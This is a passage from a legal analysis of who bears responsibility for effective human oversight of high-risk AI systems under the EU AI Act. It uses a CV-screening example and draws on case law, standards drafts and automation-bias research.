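If the provider is responsible for oversight at every customer, and the required protection is the same everywhere, the customers least able to oversee the system become the provider's greatest legal risk. It can respond by refusing to sell to them. Take the provider with 200 customers, ten of which have only half a minute to review each rejection. If each of the ten pays €6,000 a year and a version that works for them would cost €150,000 to build and test, the provider needs two and a half years of their fees to recover the money. It will probably turn them away.

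That may be the right result. Walter's principle implies that a firm should not rely on oversight that cannot work there, and an applicant gains nothing from a safeguard that exists only in the manual. But the haulage firm still has to fill its vacancies. Its office manager might read the CVs herself, or paste them into a general chatbot not designed for recruitment. Unaided people have biases too, as the Joint Research Centre's experiment showed with professionals who worked without AI. An authority therefore cannot assume that applicants are better off whenever a small firm loses access to the tool.

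Refusal also works only at the time of sale. A customer that had six recruiters in March may have two in October. To protect itself, the provider would need a contractual right to information about the customer's staffing, and perhaps a right to suspend the service. It might also start to track how long each reviewer spends on each file. Applicants could benefit, but a software company would then be monitoring recruiters it does not employ.

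Alternatively, the provider could build every copy for its weakest customer. It might add a timer that stops anyone from confirming a rejection for three minutes. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case before they decide seems to reduce the influence of the machine's suggestion, although people then accept the system less readily. A timer therefore makes sense in some workplaces. At a large employer that reviews 2,000 rejections a month, half of which an experienced recruiter can settle in one minute, it would waste about 33 hours a month. Recruiters with nothing to do for two minutes tend to open another window, and may not pay much attention to the file when they return.

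Providers could avoid some of this waste by offering different settings. The objective test, too, requires them to design for a range of customers, but only those they should foresee. Any account of how providers would behave is a prediction, because the duties do not yet apply and no provider has had to price this risk.

### Overseers who correct too much

A provider that fears a finding of automation bias has a reason to make overseers distrustful, for example by displaying a notice beside every score that the result may be wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier expect the Act to encourage this because automation bias is the only bias Article 14 names, and they warn that overseers may then discount good output. The extra errors harm the deployer and may violate the rights of the people affected by the decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have chosen to tolerate human error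 as long as machines do not take over the decision.

The experiments show that overriding an AI system can do harm. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences. In the pathology experiment, if experts had refused every suggestion that contradicted them on the 25% threshold, they would have avoided 38 mistakes but lost 29 corrections. That is a net gain of nine estimates in 560, and they would have given up the general improvement in accuracy that the AI brought. In recruitment, mistakenly reinstating an applicant benefits that applicant, but if there are only 20 interview places, somebody else loses one.

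This problem arises whenever the law demands results from human oversight, whichever deployer the authority looks at. It is probably worse under the subjective test, because the screen is the only thing the provider can change in a badly run workplace, so the provider will keep adding warnings to it. An authority could address this by counting both the wrong outputs that overseers accept and the right ones that they override.

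Counting errors in this way also gives a reason to look at actual deployers. One firm's recruiters may approve nearly everything the CV sorter suggests, while another's distrust it and reinstate applicants almost at random. A warning strong enough for the trusting recruiters would make the distrustful recruiters' decisions worse, and a warning designed for the average firm could fail at both firms. The provider could make the warning's strength adjustable, but then someone at each firm would have to find out which way its recruiters err.

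## The deployer's own duty

A firm is responsible for finding out which way its own recruiters err. The best reason for judging a provider by the expected deployer is that the provider designs its product before it meets most of its customers. That reason does not apply to a deployer, which knows its staff, deadlines and applicants. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 93* gives the legislators' view that deployers best understand how they will use a system in practice and can therefore identify significant risks that nobody foresaw during development.

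An authority that examines a deployer should therefore consider its actual circumstances without treating them as an excuse. The office manager's single afternoon is evidence of what the haulage firm's oversight can achieve. Whether that is enough depends on what the applicants stand to lose, regardless of the firm's finances.

### Necessary for the task

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". No court has interpreted these words yet. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers*, overseers should have the competence, training and authority to fulfil their tasks properly, and competence includes an adequate level of AI literacy. What is necessary therefore depends on the overseer's tasks, not on the deployer's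 budget.

An overseer can have some of the four things and lack the others. A recruiter with ten years' experience is competent in her trade but lacks training if she has never learned what the CV sorter's score measures. Corrêa and colleagues think overseers also need a kind of competence that no provider can supply, which is knowledge of the setting in which they use the system, including the groups of people it affects and where they live. At a firm that recruits drivers from abroad, that might mean knowing which foreign licences are valid. The recruiter lacks authority if she can reinstate an applicant only with the consent of a manager who never gives it.

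"Support" is the least clear of the four. Article 26 does not define it or mention time, so anyone who thinks the office manager's 36 seconds per file breach paragraph 2 has to rely mainly on this word. Support is better read as including time, because even a trained and fully authorised overseer cannot do the task without time to open the files. The firm's lawyer could argue, less convincingly, that it means only help and equipment. Support probably also includes someone to ask about a doubtful case, and a stand-in when the overseer is ill.

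Laux and Ruschemeier base the deployer's share of responsibility for automation bias on paragraph 2, read together with Article 14. A deployer can train its staff about the bias, test how susceptible people are to it before giving them the role, and form more varied teams. It can also spread the work more evenly, which reduces the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

The deployer's duty under Article 26(2) is stricter than the amended AI literacy duty in Article 4, which requires a company to support its staff's learning but not to guarantee the result. Article 26(2) refers to people who *have* the necessary competence and training. A firm that sends its office manager on a course she cannot follow may have complied with Article 4, but it still lacks a competent overseer. The present tense also suggests that the duty continues. If two of three recruiters leave, the firm must check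 again whether the third has the support she needs.

*Deployer obligations*, a summary for businesses by the Austrian regulator RTR, leaves the oversight tools to the provider and the choice of people to the deployer, much as the divided reading does. The summary is too short to be strong evidence of what the Act means.

### Freedom to organise the work

Under Article 26(3), the firm may organise the reviews as it likes. It can assign them to the office manager, a driver with a background in personnel or an outside agency, and hold them on Tuesdays or at the end of the month.

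Corrêa and colleagues argue that this freedom obliges the deployer to first identify and test the overseer's tasks, because only the deployer can decide what part a person plays alongside the AI system in its organisation. The Act does not state this obligation, and Corrêa and colleagues criticise it for portraying the deployer as merely carrying out the provider's measures. Their argument still makes practical sense, since a firm can hardly know what competence is "necessary" for a task it has never defined. At the firm whose applicants write in five languages, a proper review takes six minutes, not three. The firm could have discovered this in a two-hour trial with 20 files before using the tool on real applicants.

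Some deployers have to put their arrangements in writing. Article 27 requires them to produce a fundamental rights impact assessment, which sets out how their use of a system may affect people's rights. This account follows the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, which has the wording from before the Omnibus amended the article in July 2026. The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, when they use Annex III systems other than those for critical infrastructure. It also covers anyone who uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. A public hospital group would have to write an assessment for its CV sorter, but the haulage firm would not.

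The hospital group must describe the process in which it will use the tool, how long and how often it will use it, and which groups of people the tool is likely to affect "in the specific context". It must set out the risks to those people and what it will do if the risks materialise. Under point (e), it must also describe how it implements the oversight measures, "according to the instructions for use". It must do all this before first use, notify the market surveillance authority of the results, and update the information when it considers that something has changed.

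Almost everything on this list is about the particular deployer. The provider's instructions define which measures the hospital group must describe, but its description of how it carries them out has to mention its six recruiters and their hours. A deployer may reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, only "in similar cases". If a group runs a second hospital where one clerk handles all the applications, the case does not look similar, even with the same software.

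One weakness of Article 27 as a safeguard is that it requires a description of oversight but does not forbid the deployer to start using the system with oversight it has honestly described as thin. The document would then mainly serve as evidence of a breach of Article 26(2). An authority should not ignore the haulage firm's staffing just because the firm is exempt from the paperwork, since Article 26(2) applies to every deployer of a high-risk system.

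### A fork-lift truck on a sloping yard

The opening words of Article 26(3) also preserve the deployer's other obligations under EU and national law. One of them is much older than the Act and is already close to the divided reading.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/104/EC* (2009) codifies rules on work equipment that go back to 1989. Under Article 4, an employer must provide equipment that complies with relevant EU product law. But Article 4 applies "without prejudice to Article 3", which requires the employer to ensure the equipment is suitable for the work or properly adapted to it. When choosing equipment, the employer must consider the specific working conditions and hazards in its own undertaking.

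Suppose the haulage firm buys a CE-marked fork-lift truck that is safe on a level warehouse floor and drives it on a sloping gravel yard. The truck still conforms if the manufacturer clearly limited it to level ground and did not market it for yards like this one. As the employer, the firm has to buy a different truck, level the yard or keep the truck indoors. An inspector can examine the yard without reopening the manufacturer's assessment, and the firm cannot use the CE marking as a defence to what the inspector finds.

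The Directive also requires written instructions to be comprehensible to "the workers concerned", so a Finnish manual is no use to a driver who reads only Romanian. Article 9 requires adequate training for those who use the equipment, and Article 5 requires a special inspection of certain equipment after exceptional events such as modifications, accidents or long periods of inactivity. A comparable rule for the CV sorter would require the firm to recheck its oversight if its only trained recruiter resigned.

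The Directive supports Article 26 only by analogy, because it protects workers. It helps the surgeon and nurses who work beside the robot but not the patient, and a rejected applicant is not using work equipment. It does show that the two layers can work together, because employers and manufacturers have lived for decades with a rule under which a lawful machine can be wrong for a particular workplace.

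### Measures judged by their effects

Data protection law provides the closest comparison for how an authority should examine a deployer. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to keep the data secure. An employer that runs applications through a CV sorter will normally be a controller.

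In July 2019 the media revealed that hackers had broken into the Bulgarian tax agency's computers and published personal data online. The breach affected more than six million people. One of them sued for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared that someone would misuse her data. The dispute led to *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), in which the Court of Justice of the EU explained how national courts should review security measures.

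The Court first held that a successful attack does not in itself prove that the measures were inadequate, because the GDPR requires controllers to reduce risks, not to eliminate them all. By the same reasoning, if a recruiter overlooked one good applicant, that would not prove that the employer's oversight was unsuitable.

It then set out a two-stage review. The national court first identifies the risks of the particular processing, including their likelihood and severity. It then assesses whether the controller's measures suit those risks, given what current technology allows, the cost of the measures, and the nature, scale and purpose of the processing. The controller has some discretion in choosing its measures, but the court must examine their content, how the controller applied them and their practical effects, not only how the controller intended to comply.

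An authority applying this to Article 26(2) would look beyond the haulage firm's rota. If the rota allows three minutes per file and the tool's records show that the office manager closed most files within 40 seconds, the records matter more. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep any logs they control for a suitable period, generally at least six months, so the evidence should often exist.

The Court also placed the burden of proof on the controller, which is harder to transfer to the AI Act. That burden rests on the GDPR's accountability principle, which requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance. Article 26 of the AI Act has no equally general rule for deployers. It requires them to cooperate with the authorities, which is a weaker duty.

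### Firms that cannot afford the reviews

A concrete examination could still lead to leniency if the authority counted the deployer's lack of money among the circumstances. The GDPR gives that argument some support, since Article 32 lists the costs of implementation among the relevant factors. But this means the cost of the measure, which a court weighs against the risk to the people whose data are at stake. The Court of Justice did not suggest that a poor controller may leave data less secure than a rich one facing the same risk.

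Article 26(2) gives a small deployer less support for an argument about cost. It does not mention cost, and it lacks the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate", which qualifies the overseers' abilities in Article 14(4). Article 26 makes special provision for banks, which can meet the monitoring duty through their own governance rules, and for police forces, which need not disclose sensitive operational data, but not for small firms. The recitals of the workplace Directive address the same tension between cost and safety. Recital 4 warns against burdens that would hold back small and medium-sized businesses, but under recital 7 safety should not be subordinate to "purely economic considerations", so the price of a guard does not excuse an employer from fitting one to a saw.

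A small deployer may still do less in total, because it usually has less to oversee. A bakery whose tool rejects 15 applicants a month needs one competent person for 45 minutes, if each file takes three minutes. It doesn't need six recruiters or a written oversight strategy, but each of its 15 applicants would get the same attention as an applicant to the hospital group.

Reviewing the haulage firm's 400 rejections at three minutes each takes 20 hours, but the office manager has only four. The firm could hire a temporary recruiter for the other 16 hours, which would cost €480 at €30 an hour. It could also spread the reviews over several weeks, ask the provider for a setting that needs fewer of them, or use the tool only for vacancies that produce no more than 80 rejections. When a firm with options like these says it could not comply, it often means that it did not budget for the reviews.

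If none of them works, the firm has to stop using the tool for that purpose. Article 26(1) requires deployers to use the system in accordance with the instructions, and Article 26(2) requires them to give overseers the necessary support, so a firm that can do neither is in breach for as long as it continues that use. The express duty to suspend use in Article 26(5) applies to deployers that follow the instructions and have reason to think that a risk may result, but the haulage firm is not following them.

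The strongest objection is that the firm may turn to something worse, such as a general chatbot. Applicants would not be better off, and the firm might not be either. Under Article 25, a company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose its provider did not intend can become the provider itself, with all of a provider's duties. This risk is a good reason for providers to offer versions that small firms can manage, and for authorities to explain the rules to those firms early, but it does not show that a 36-second review is enough.

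Many small deployers may not know that they have duties of their own. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an adviser who prepares deployers for the Act describes the belief that compliance is "the vendor's job". This is one practitioner's impression from clients, not a survey finding. The adviser expects authorities to care less about whether a legal team can recite Article 26 than about evidence of how a firm uses, monitors and logs each system.

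### Instructions that ask too little

A better-staffed employer could have the opposite problem. Suppose the provider's instructions allow 20 seconds to review each rejection, and a hospital follows them. Its recruiters miss most of the tool's mistakes because nobody can read a CV properly in that time. The hospital has still complied with paragraph 1, which requires it to use the tool according to the instructions.

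The deployer must still comply with paragraph 2, which is a separate duty. If the task needs three minutes, a recruiter who has only 20 seconds lacks the necessary support, no matter who set the time limit. The legislators added this duty during negotiations. Under the 2021 proposal, following the instructions could have been enough.

Paragraph 5 is the clearest evidence that following the instructions is not always enough, because its duty to suspend use and report the risk without undue delay would otherwise be pointless.

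The hospital's reliance on the provider still matters. The provider tested the tool and the hospital did not, so on the first day the hospital may have no reason to doubt that 20 seconds is enough. But if a senior recruiter rereads 100 of the confirmed rejections at her own pace after two months and finds that five were plainly wrong, the hospital then has a reason. Under EU market surveillance law, a product presents a risk when its potential harm goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable, so a single mistake would not force the hospital to switch the tool off. Five wrong rejections in every hundred, across thousands of applicants, might force it to.

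A careless deployer could try to avoid ever having "reason to consider" that its system may present a risk. It must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", but those instructions may require little monitoring. If they tell the hospital only to check that the software is running, it might never reread a file. One answer is to read "have reason to consider" as covering what a deployer in the hospital's position ought to have noticed from the logs, complaints and staff comments that reached it. The authority would still start from the hospital's actual circumstances, but it would not accept wilful ignorance as an excuse.

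### A fairness threshold of 80%

Instructions can also contain the provider's view of what counts as a fair result. Laux and Ruschemeier take a hiring example from an earlier paper by Langer, Baum and Schlicker. A provider sells a tool that selects candidates for interview. It specifies that a minority group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's rate, and expects the tool to meet that minimum.

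Ten men and ten women apply. The tool selects four men and three women, so the selection rates are 4/10 = 0.40 for men and 3/10 = 0.30 for women. The ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 75%, which is below the provider's threshold. The overseer has numerical evidence that the selection was unfair, but Laux and Ruschemeier point out that she or her supervisor may still judge it fair.

She would have good reason to hesitate with numbers this small. Selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 100%. If the employer has seven interview places and applies the threshold to both sexes, every result fails it, because the most even split possible is four to three. If the tool had selected 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, the ratio would still be 75%, but a gap that size would almost never arise by chance.

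Laux and Ruschemeier base their legal argument that the threshold does not bind the overseer on the purpose of oversight, not on small numbers. Under Article 14, oversight has to protect fundamental rights as well as catch inaccurate output, so the overseer must consider EU non-discrimination law rather than the provider's own statistic. A provider cannot change that law by printing a percentage in a manual, and the courts have relied less on statistics in this area than on context and judicial intuition.

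The threshold can mislead in both directions. A ratio of 75% may have a lawful explanation, for example if the job requires a particular licence that fewer of the women hold and the requirement is justified. Unlawful treatment can also occur when the ratio is 95%. If the tool marks down a woman because her CV mentions a pregnancy, she has suffered discrimination however many other women the employer interviews.

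The employer still may not ignore the ratio. If the instructions tell recruiters to investigate whenever it falls below 80%, Article 26(1) requires them to investigate, but they may reach their own conclusion. An overseer who may only compare the ratio with the threshold lacks the authority that Article 26(2) requires. An overseer also needs enough competence to recognise when the ratio and the law might lead to different results, and somebody to ask. The office manager probably has neither, and most recruiters would need a lawyer for the difficult cases.

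Laux and Ruschemeier also conclude that if the provider, the deployer and the courts can each have a different idea of the correct result, it is difficult to establish that automation bias distorted any particular decision. The employer who accepted the four-to-three selection may have trusted the tool too much, or may have thought about it and been right.

### When the score has already decided

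A related question arises in data protection law about the person who signs off on a decision. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects for them. The CJEU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as *SCHUFA*, concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculated how likely people were to repay their debts. The agency supplied these scores to customers such as banks, which made the loan decisions.

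The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's description that, in practice, a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Verfassungsblog (2023) interprets this as a factual finding about how banks used the score. The fact that a person at the bank formally had the last word was not decisive.

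Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an employer can comply with Article 26(2) and still make decisions that count as automated under the GDPR. Suppose the haulage firm trains the office manager and gives her full authority, but she confirms all 400 rejections because she trusts the tool. The firm would formally have a qualified overseer, but the tool would in effect be deciding who gets an interview.

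The rate of agreement is a poor guide, though. In the invented example of the two firms, the well-staffed firm reinstated 60 of 2,000 rejected applicants a month and the other firm 25, so their reviewers confirmed 97% and almost 99% of the rejections. Both figures could be described as "almost all". When most of a tool's rejections are right, careful and careless reviewers alike agree with it nearly all the time. An authority would have to look at how the reviewers reached their decisions, as the Court requires for security measures.

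The guidelines of the Article 29 Working Party, the EU data protection authorities' former joint body, set a fuller standard for Article 22. Corrêa and colleagues report that the reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision", or her involvement is a token gesture. This closely resembles Article 26(2), and a reviewer whose involvement is a token gesture under Article 22 is unlikely to be effective under Article 26(2). In an earlier case on airline passenger data, the Court also required member states to support the officials who check automated matches by giving them clear and precise rules. Such rules are a useful example of "support" other than time.

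The two provisions still differ in kind. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish them by whether the process can produce a decision without the person. Lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a person to be a necessary link in the process. In Article 14 oversight, the system runs by itself and someone outside the process can step in. The office manager is a necessary link if no rejection goes out until she clicks. She has the Article 14 role if the tool sends rejections automatically and she can recall them. The first arrangement looks better under the GDPR, but it protects applicants little if she clicks without reading. One person can have both roles, and Baum and Laux consider this a problem that the design has to address.

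*SCHUFA* could also support a subjective test for the provider. The credit agency's legal position depended on what its customers did with the score, roughly as a provider's compliance would depend on the haulage firm's staffing under such a test. But the agency itself processed each person's data and issued each score. A company that only supplies software normally has no influence on what its customers do with applicants' data, so Laux and Ruschemeier do not regard provider and deployer as joint controllers unless a specific contract makes them so. A provider that runs the CV sorter on its own computers, scores the applicants itself and sends each employer a finished shortlist is much closer to the credit agency's position.

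## Compliance and enforcement under each test

Providers must choose a reading before any court confirms one, because the reading determines whom they test a product on and what they ask of their customers. The table compares the three readings for a system like the CV sorter. The column for the subjective test assumes that every applicant must receive the same protection.

| | Objective test | Subjective test | Divided reading |
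|---|---|---|---|
| Provider: design | Make the measures work for the whole range of deployers it should expect | Make them work for each customer, with adaptations if necessary | As under the objective test |
| Provider: user testing | Test each version and setting on people who resemble the expected overseers | Also test with each customer's overseers, and again when staff or workload change | As under the objective test |
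| Provider: instructions for use | State the time, skills and authority that each measure needs, at levels the market can meet | Also fit them to the particular customer | As under the objective test |
| Provider: conditions of sale | Keep the marketing in line with the deployers it has tested for | Ask about staffing, then adapt the product or refuse the sale | As under the objective test |
| Provider: post-market monitoring | Look for patterns across customers | Follow staffing and results at every customer | As under the objective test |
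| Deployer | Do what the expected deployer would do | Give its own overseers what they need; the provider also answers for a shortfall | Give its own overseers what they need, and answer alone for a shortfall that the provider could not foresee |
| Notified body | Examine the evidence about expected deployers and issue one certificate | Examine workplaces as well, for which the Act has no procedure | As under the objective test |
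| Market surveillance authority | Examine the design once, for all buyers | Inspect a workplace before it can clear or blame the provider | Examine the design for the provider and the workplace for the deployer |

The readings differ most when the provider sells the system. Under the objective test or the divided reading, the provider can sell subscriptions by credit card, as long as it advertises to the kinds of employer it has tested for. Under the subjective test, it needs to know how many rejections each buyer expects and who will read them.

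Instructions for use matter under every reading, but in different ways. Under the objective test, they set the conditions under which the provider's evidence holds. Under the subjective test, they protect the provider much less, because a measure is unsuitable for the haulage firm if the firm cannot follow the instructions. Under the divided reading, a buyer can also use them to see what oversight will require of it. If the instructions call for three minutes per rejection from someone who has completed a two-hour course, the haulage firm can work out how many hours it needs before it buys.

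The subjective test would also require more monitoring after the sale than the objective test. The provider has to monitor every customer, because one that rushes its reviews is enough to put the provider in breach.

Only some providers deal with a notified body, including the manufacturer of the surgical robot and some providers of biometric systems. Under Annex VII of the Act, the body examines the provider's documentation and may ask for further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body carries out its own. Its certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for an Annex I system. A stadium will replace its stewards many times in four years, so a certificate that depended on their competence would soon be out of date.

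### Checklists and experiments

All three readings need some way to find out whether an oversight measure works. Langer and colleagues expect methods to range from simple checklists to experiments with real overseers.

A checklist turns Article 14 into items that an auditor can tick. Langer and colleagues give examples such as whether someone has told the overseer about her tendency to trust the system too much, whether she has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. Checking these items costs little, and a small firm can do it without specialists. But an auditor could tick all three at the haulage firm after a one-hour course, while the office manager still had 36 seconds per file. Langer and colleagues warn that with checklists, people risk assuming compliance without checking that oversight works. A checklist could also grow indefinitely, since its items could specify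 the overseer's skills or maximum shift length in ever more detail.

Researchers can use an experiment to measure how many of the system's mistakes overseers catch and to compare two designs, such as two ways of explaining a score. Experiments are expensive, and someone with a background in psychology or human-computer interaction has to plan and interpret them. One study is seldom enough, so Langer and colleagues suggest that requirements may have to rest on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies.

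Some rough arithmetic shows which test this method suits. Suppose the provider wants to confirm that trained recruiters with three minutes per file catch 60% of the CV sorter's mistakes. It plants mistakes in a set of files and counts how many the recruiters find. To measure a rate near 60% to within five percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, it needs this many planted mistakes:

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 369

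If every fifth file contains a mistake and each recruiter reads 25 files, the study takes 74 recruiters and about 93 hours of their time, or just under €2,800 at €30 an hour. The true cost would be higher, because one recruiter's misses are not independent of each other, so the provider would need more recruiters, and because the psychologist may well cost more than all the recruiters together. A company with 200 customers can probably still afford the study once per version.

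The haulage firm has one reviewer. To measure her detection rate even to within ten percentage points, the provider would need up to 96 planted mistakes in 480 files. At 36 seconds each, the files would take her 4 hours and 48 minutes, which is longer than the afternoon she has for her real reviews. She would probably also be more alert than usual, because one in five test files would be wrong, compared with perhaps one in twenty in her normal work. To match her normal work, the test would need 1,920 files. The result would no longer apply if she resigned.

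Experiments therefore suit the objective test, which requires one good answer about a class of users. An authority applying the subjective test would have to use checklists for most small deployers, even though it chose that test to find out whether oversight really works there. The divided reading allows a cheaper combination, in which the provider runs the experiment and publishes the conditions under which it succeeded, and each deployer checks whether it meets them. This resembles the compromise Langer and colleagues propose, in which an auditor starts with a checklist and runs an experiment if the result is unclear.

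Laux and Ruschemeier say that empirically testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias could be a gold standard, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies will require anything so costly. They propose instead a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

Context matters under either method. A driver supervising an autonomous vehicle needs to stay vigilant for hours. Langer and colleagues think overseers in hiring and credit scoring may need training in ethical reasoning. A test that works for one type of system can therefore miss the main danger in another.

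### The draft European standard

Harmonised standards could settle much of this, but none yet covers human oversight. The draft European standard that lawyers and regulators usually cite, prEN 18229-1, no longer deals with the subject. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that by February the drafting group had sent the Commission a single text on logging, transparency and human oversight. The version of Part 1 that went out for comment in May, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from the European standardisation organisations CEN and CENELEC, covered only logging.

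Human oversight is now covered in Part 3 of the draft standard, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its catalogue entry for *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Before providers can rely on it, the draft must become a European standard, and the Commission must then publish its reference in the Official Journal.

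The quality management standard, EN 18286, allows a guess at when the oversight standard will become applicable, though it is only one example. ETUC reports that the public enquiry on EN 18286 closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour. The standard was nevertheless out by 30 July, when CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. If the oversight standard also takes eight and a half months from the close of its enquiry, it would become applicable in late June 2027, about five months before the high-risk duties begin for Annex III systems.

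The drafters can also save time by skipping the final vote if the enquiry goes well and dealing with the comments in the next version, under a decision that CEN and CENELEC (2025) describe as exceptional and temporary. This affects quality because the first edition might be published with known faults. For example, if a trade union objects that the draft overlooks small, understaffed employers, the fix might have to wait for the next version.

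DIN's contents list outlines a risk-based process. The provider identifies risk scenarios, works out how much time a person has to react, and selects measures from three categories: review after the event, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Separate clauses cover overload, the review of oversight assignments, testing for automation bias, and the conditions for measures that deployers carry out. The effect on the haulage firm depends on how strict these clauses are. The overload clause, for example, could limit the number of files per hour or only state that people get tired.

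BSI, the British standards body, describes the draft standard in its notice *AI trustworthiness framework* as not specific to any sector and mainly for providers, the organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, expected in its article *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) that the standard would cover the competences overseers need, as part of the information in the instructions for use. A provider can describe those competences for a class of deployers, and each deployer can then check its own staff against the description.

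### Which test a presumption of conformity favours

A presumption of conformity favours the objective test for the provider because it applies to any system built to the standard, regardless of who buys it. The European Commission's standardisation request limits the presumption to the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 that the cited standard covers.

Those articles do not include Article 26. A hospital that buys a CV sorter built to the standard can presume that the product conforms, but not that its own recruiters have enough training or time, so the authority still has to check this. The presumption therefore leads to a result close to the divided reading, even if no one adopts that reading.

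Supporters of a subjective test can rightly reply that an authority may rebut a presumption, and that failed oversight at a real workplace is good evidence for doing so. But the authority would still have to show that the system falls short of Article 14, and the haulage firm's figures show that only if that firm is the right deployer to consider. The presumption therefore favours the objective test in practice, but it does not prove what Article 14 means.

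A provider also cannot rely on a presumption of conformity from a standard that covers a different requirement. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, notes that EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management. A provider with an excellent quality management system must still show separately that its oversight measures work.

Under the objective test, the people who write the standard strongly influence who counts as the expected deployer. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that industry interests may capture standardisation, and a committee of large software companies might well assume that the deployer has a personnel department. Outsiders can't easily check this because, as ETUC notes, drafts are confidential. The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the matter in November 2026 in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around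 development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

### The Spanish guide

The guide from Spain's supervisor, AESIA (2025), focuses far more on the actual deployer. It is not binding and predates the Omnibus, but it is the most detailed advice on Article 14 from a national authority so far.

In the guide, the deployer identifies the requirements that its business process must meet, the provider designs the system to support them, and the deployer then runs acceptance tests. The provider also supplies a governance model that sets out who supervises what and by which procedure, which the deployer adapts to its organisation. The deployer chooses how much autonomy the system gets in its use case. A "human in the loop" validates each action before it takes effect, while a "human on the loop" can reverse an action after the system has taken it. AESIA usually recommends a human in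 the loop for high-risk uses, because harm to someone's rights may be hard to undo.

This way of working suits a welfare agency that commissions its own system, but it fits badly when 200 employers subscribe to the same CV sorter, since none of them gives the provider a list of requirements. (One of the guide's two running examples is a system for granting public aid.) AESIA also leaves the adaptation to the deployer and does not make the provider responsible for the deployer's staff, which is closer to the divided reading than to a subjective test.

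The guide's most useful idea is a "forced error" mode, which makes the system produce deliberate mistakes to test whether the deployer's overseers notice them. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training. AESIA restricts it to test environments because a deliberate mistake in live use could become a real one. A deployer such as the hospital group could use the mode to test its recruiters without hiring a psychologist. Twenty deliberate mistakes would be too few to measure a recruiter's detection rate precisely, but a recruiter who accepted eighteen of them clearly would not be ready to oversee the system.

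### Proving that oversight failed

Suppose a rejected applicant complains, and the authority finds that the haulage firm's office manager confirmed a rejection that was plainly wrong. She may have trusted the tool's score, but she may also have misread the CV, agreed with the tool's low scoring of career breaks, or been interrupted by a phone call. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a single decision will rarely be enough to show automation bias, because psychologists need many data points to establish a bias and usually do so by experiment.

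The invented detection rates from the two-firm example show why. A reviewer with three minutes misses 40% of the tool's mistakes, and a reviewer with 72 seconds misses 75%. One missed mistake is then 0.75/0.40, or about 1.9, times as likely to come from the hurried reviewer, which proves very little. If an authority has ten known mistakes from the same reviewer and she missed eight of them, that result is about 27 times as likely from the hurried one:

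(0.75/0.40)⁸ × (0.25/0.60)² ≈ 27

Ten known mistakes can therefore be fairly good evidence of poor oversight, but they do not show automation bias, which means that the score changed the reviewer's judgement. To show that, the authority needs to know what she would have decided without the score. In the study of pathologists, this was known because the experts had first judged the same images without AI. An employer would have similar evidence only if its tool recorded the reviewer's provisional view before displaying the score.

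An authority could also re-create the reviews as an experiment, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to be too slow and expensive in most cases. They see some hope in a standard test for automation bias. However, psychologists still dispute how well the nearest model for such a test, the Implicit Association Test for unconscious prejudice, predicts behaviour. For some systems, there is also no agreed right answer to compare decisions with. If an AI system assists a judge, for example, only another legal procedure can establish whether the judgment was correct.

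For now, Laux and Ruschemeier think the realistic route is for an expert to review the conditions of oversight. The expert would read what the provider told overseers about automation bias and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention. However, the Act may not require the records this review needs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification. The provider of a CV sorter could argue that its log need not record when a recruiter opened and closed a file. Without those times, the expert has little to examine. The employer may also have lawfully deleted the log by the time a rejected applicant complains after seven months.

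The choice of expert may also matter. The Court of Justice relies heavily on what the parties submit. Laux and Ruschemeier note that in past cases with a lot of scientific uncertainty, the Court considered the experts' credentials and fields and whether they worked for public or private institutions. A provider whose only evidence is a study by its own staff should expect scepticism.

An authority can avoid part of this difficulty by relying on Article 14(1), because it has to show only that people could not oversee the system effectively, whatever the cause. Automation bias then matters mainly for a charge under Article 14(4)(b), which concerns awareness of the bias.

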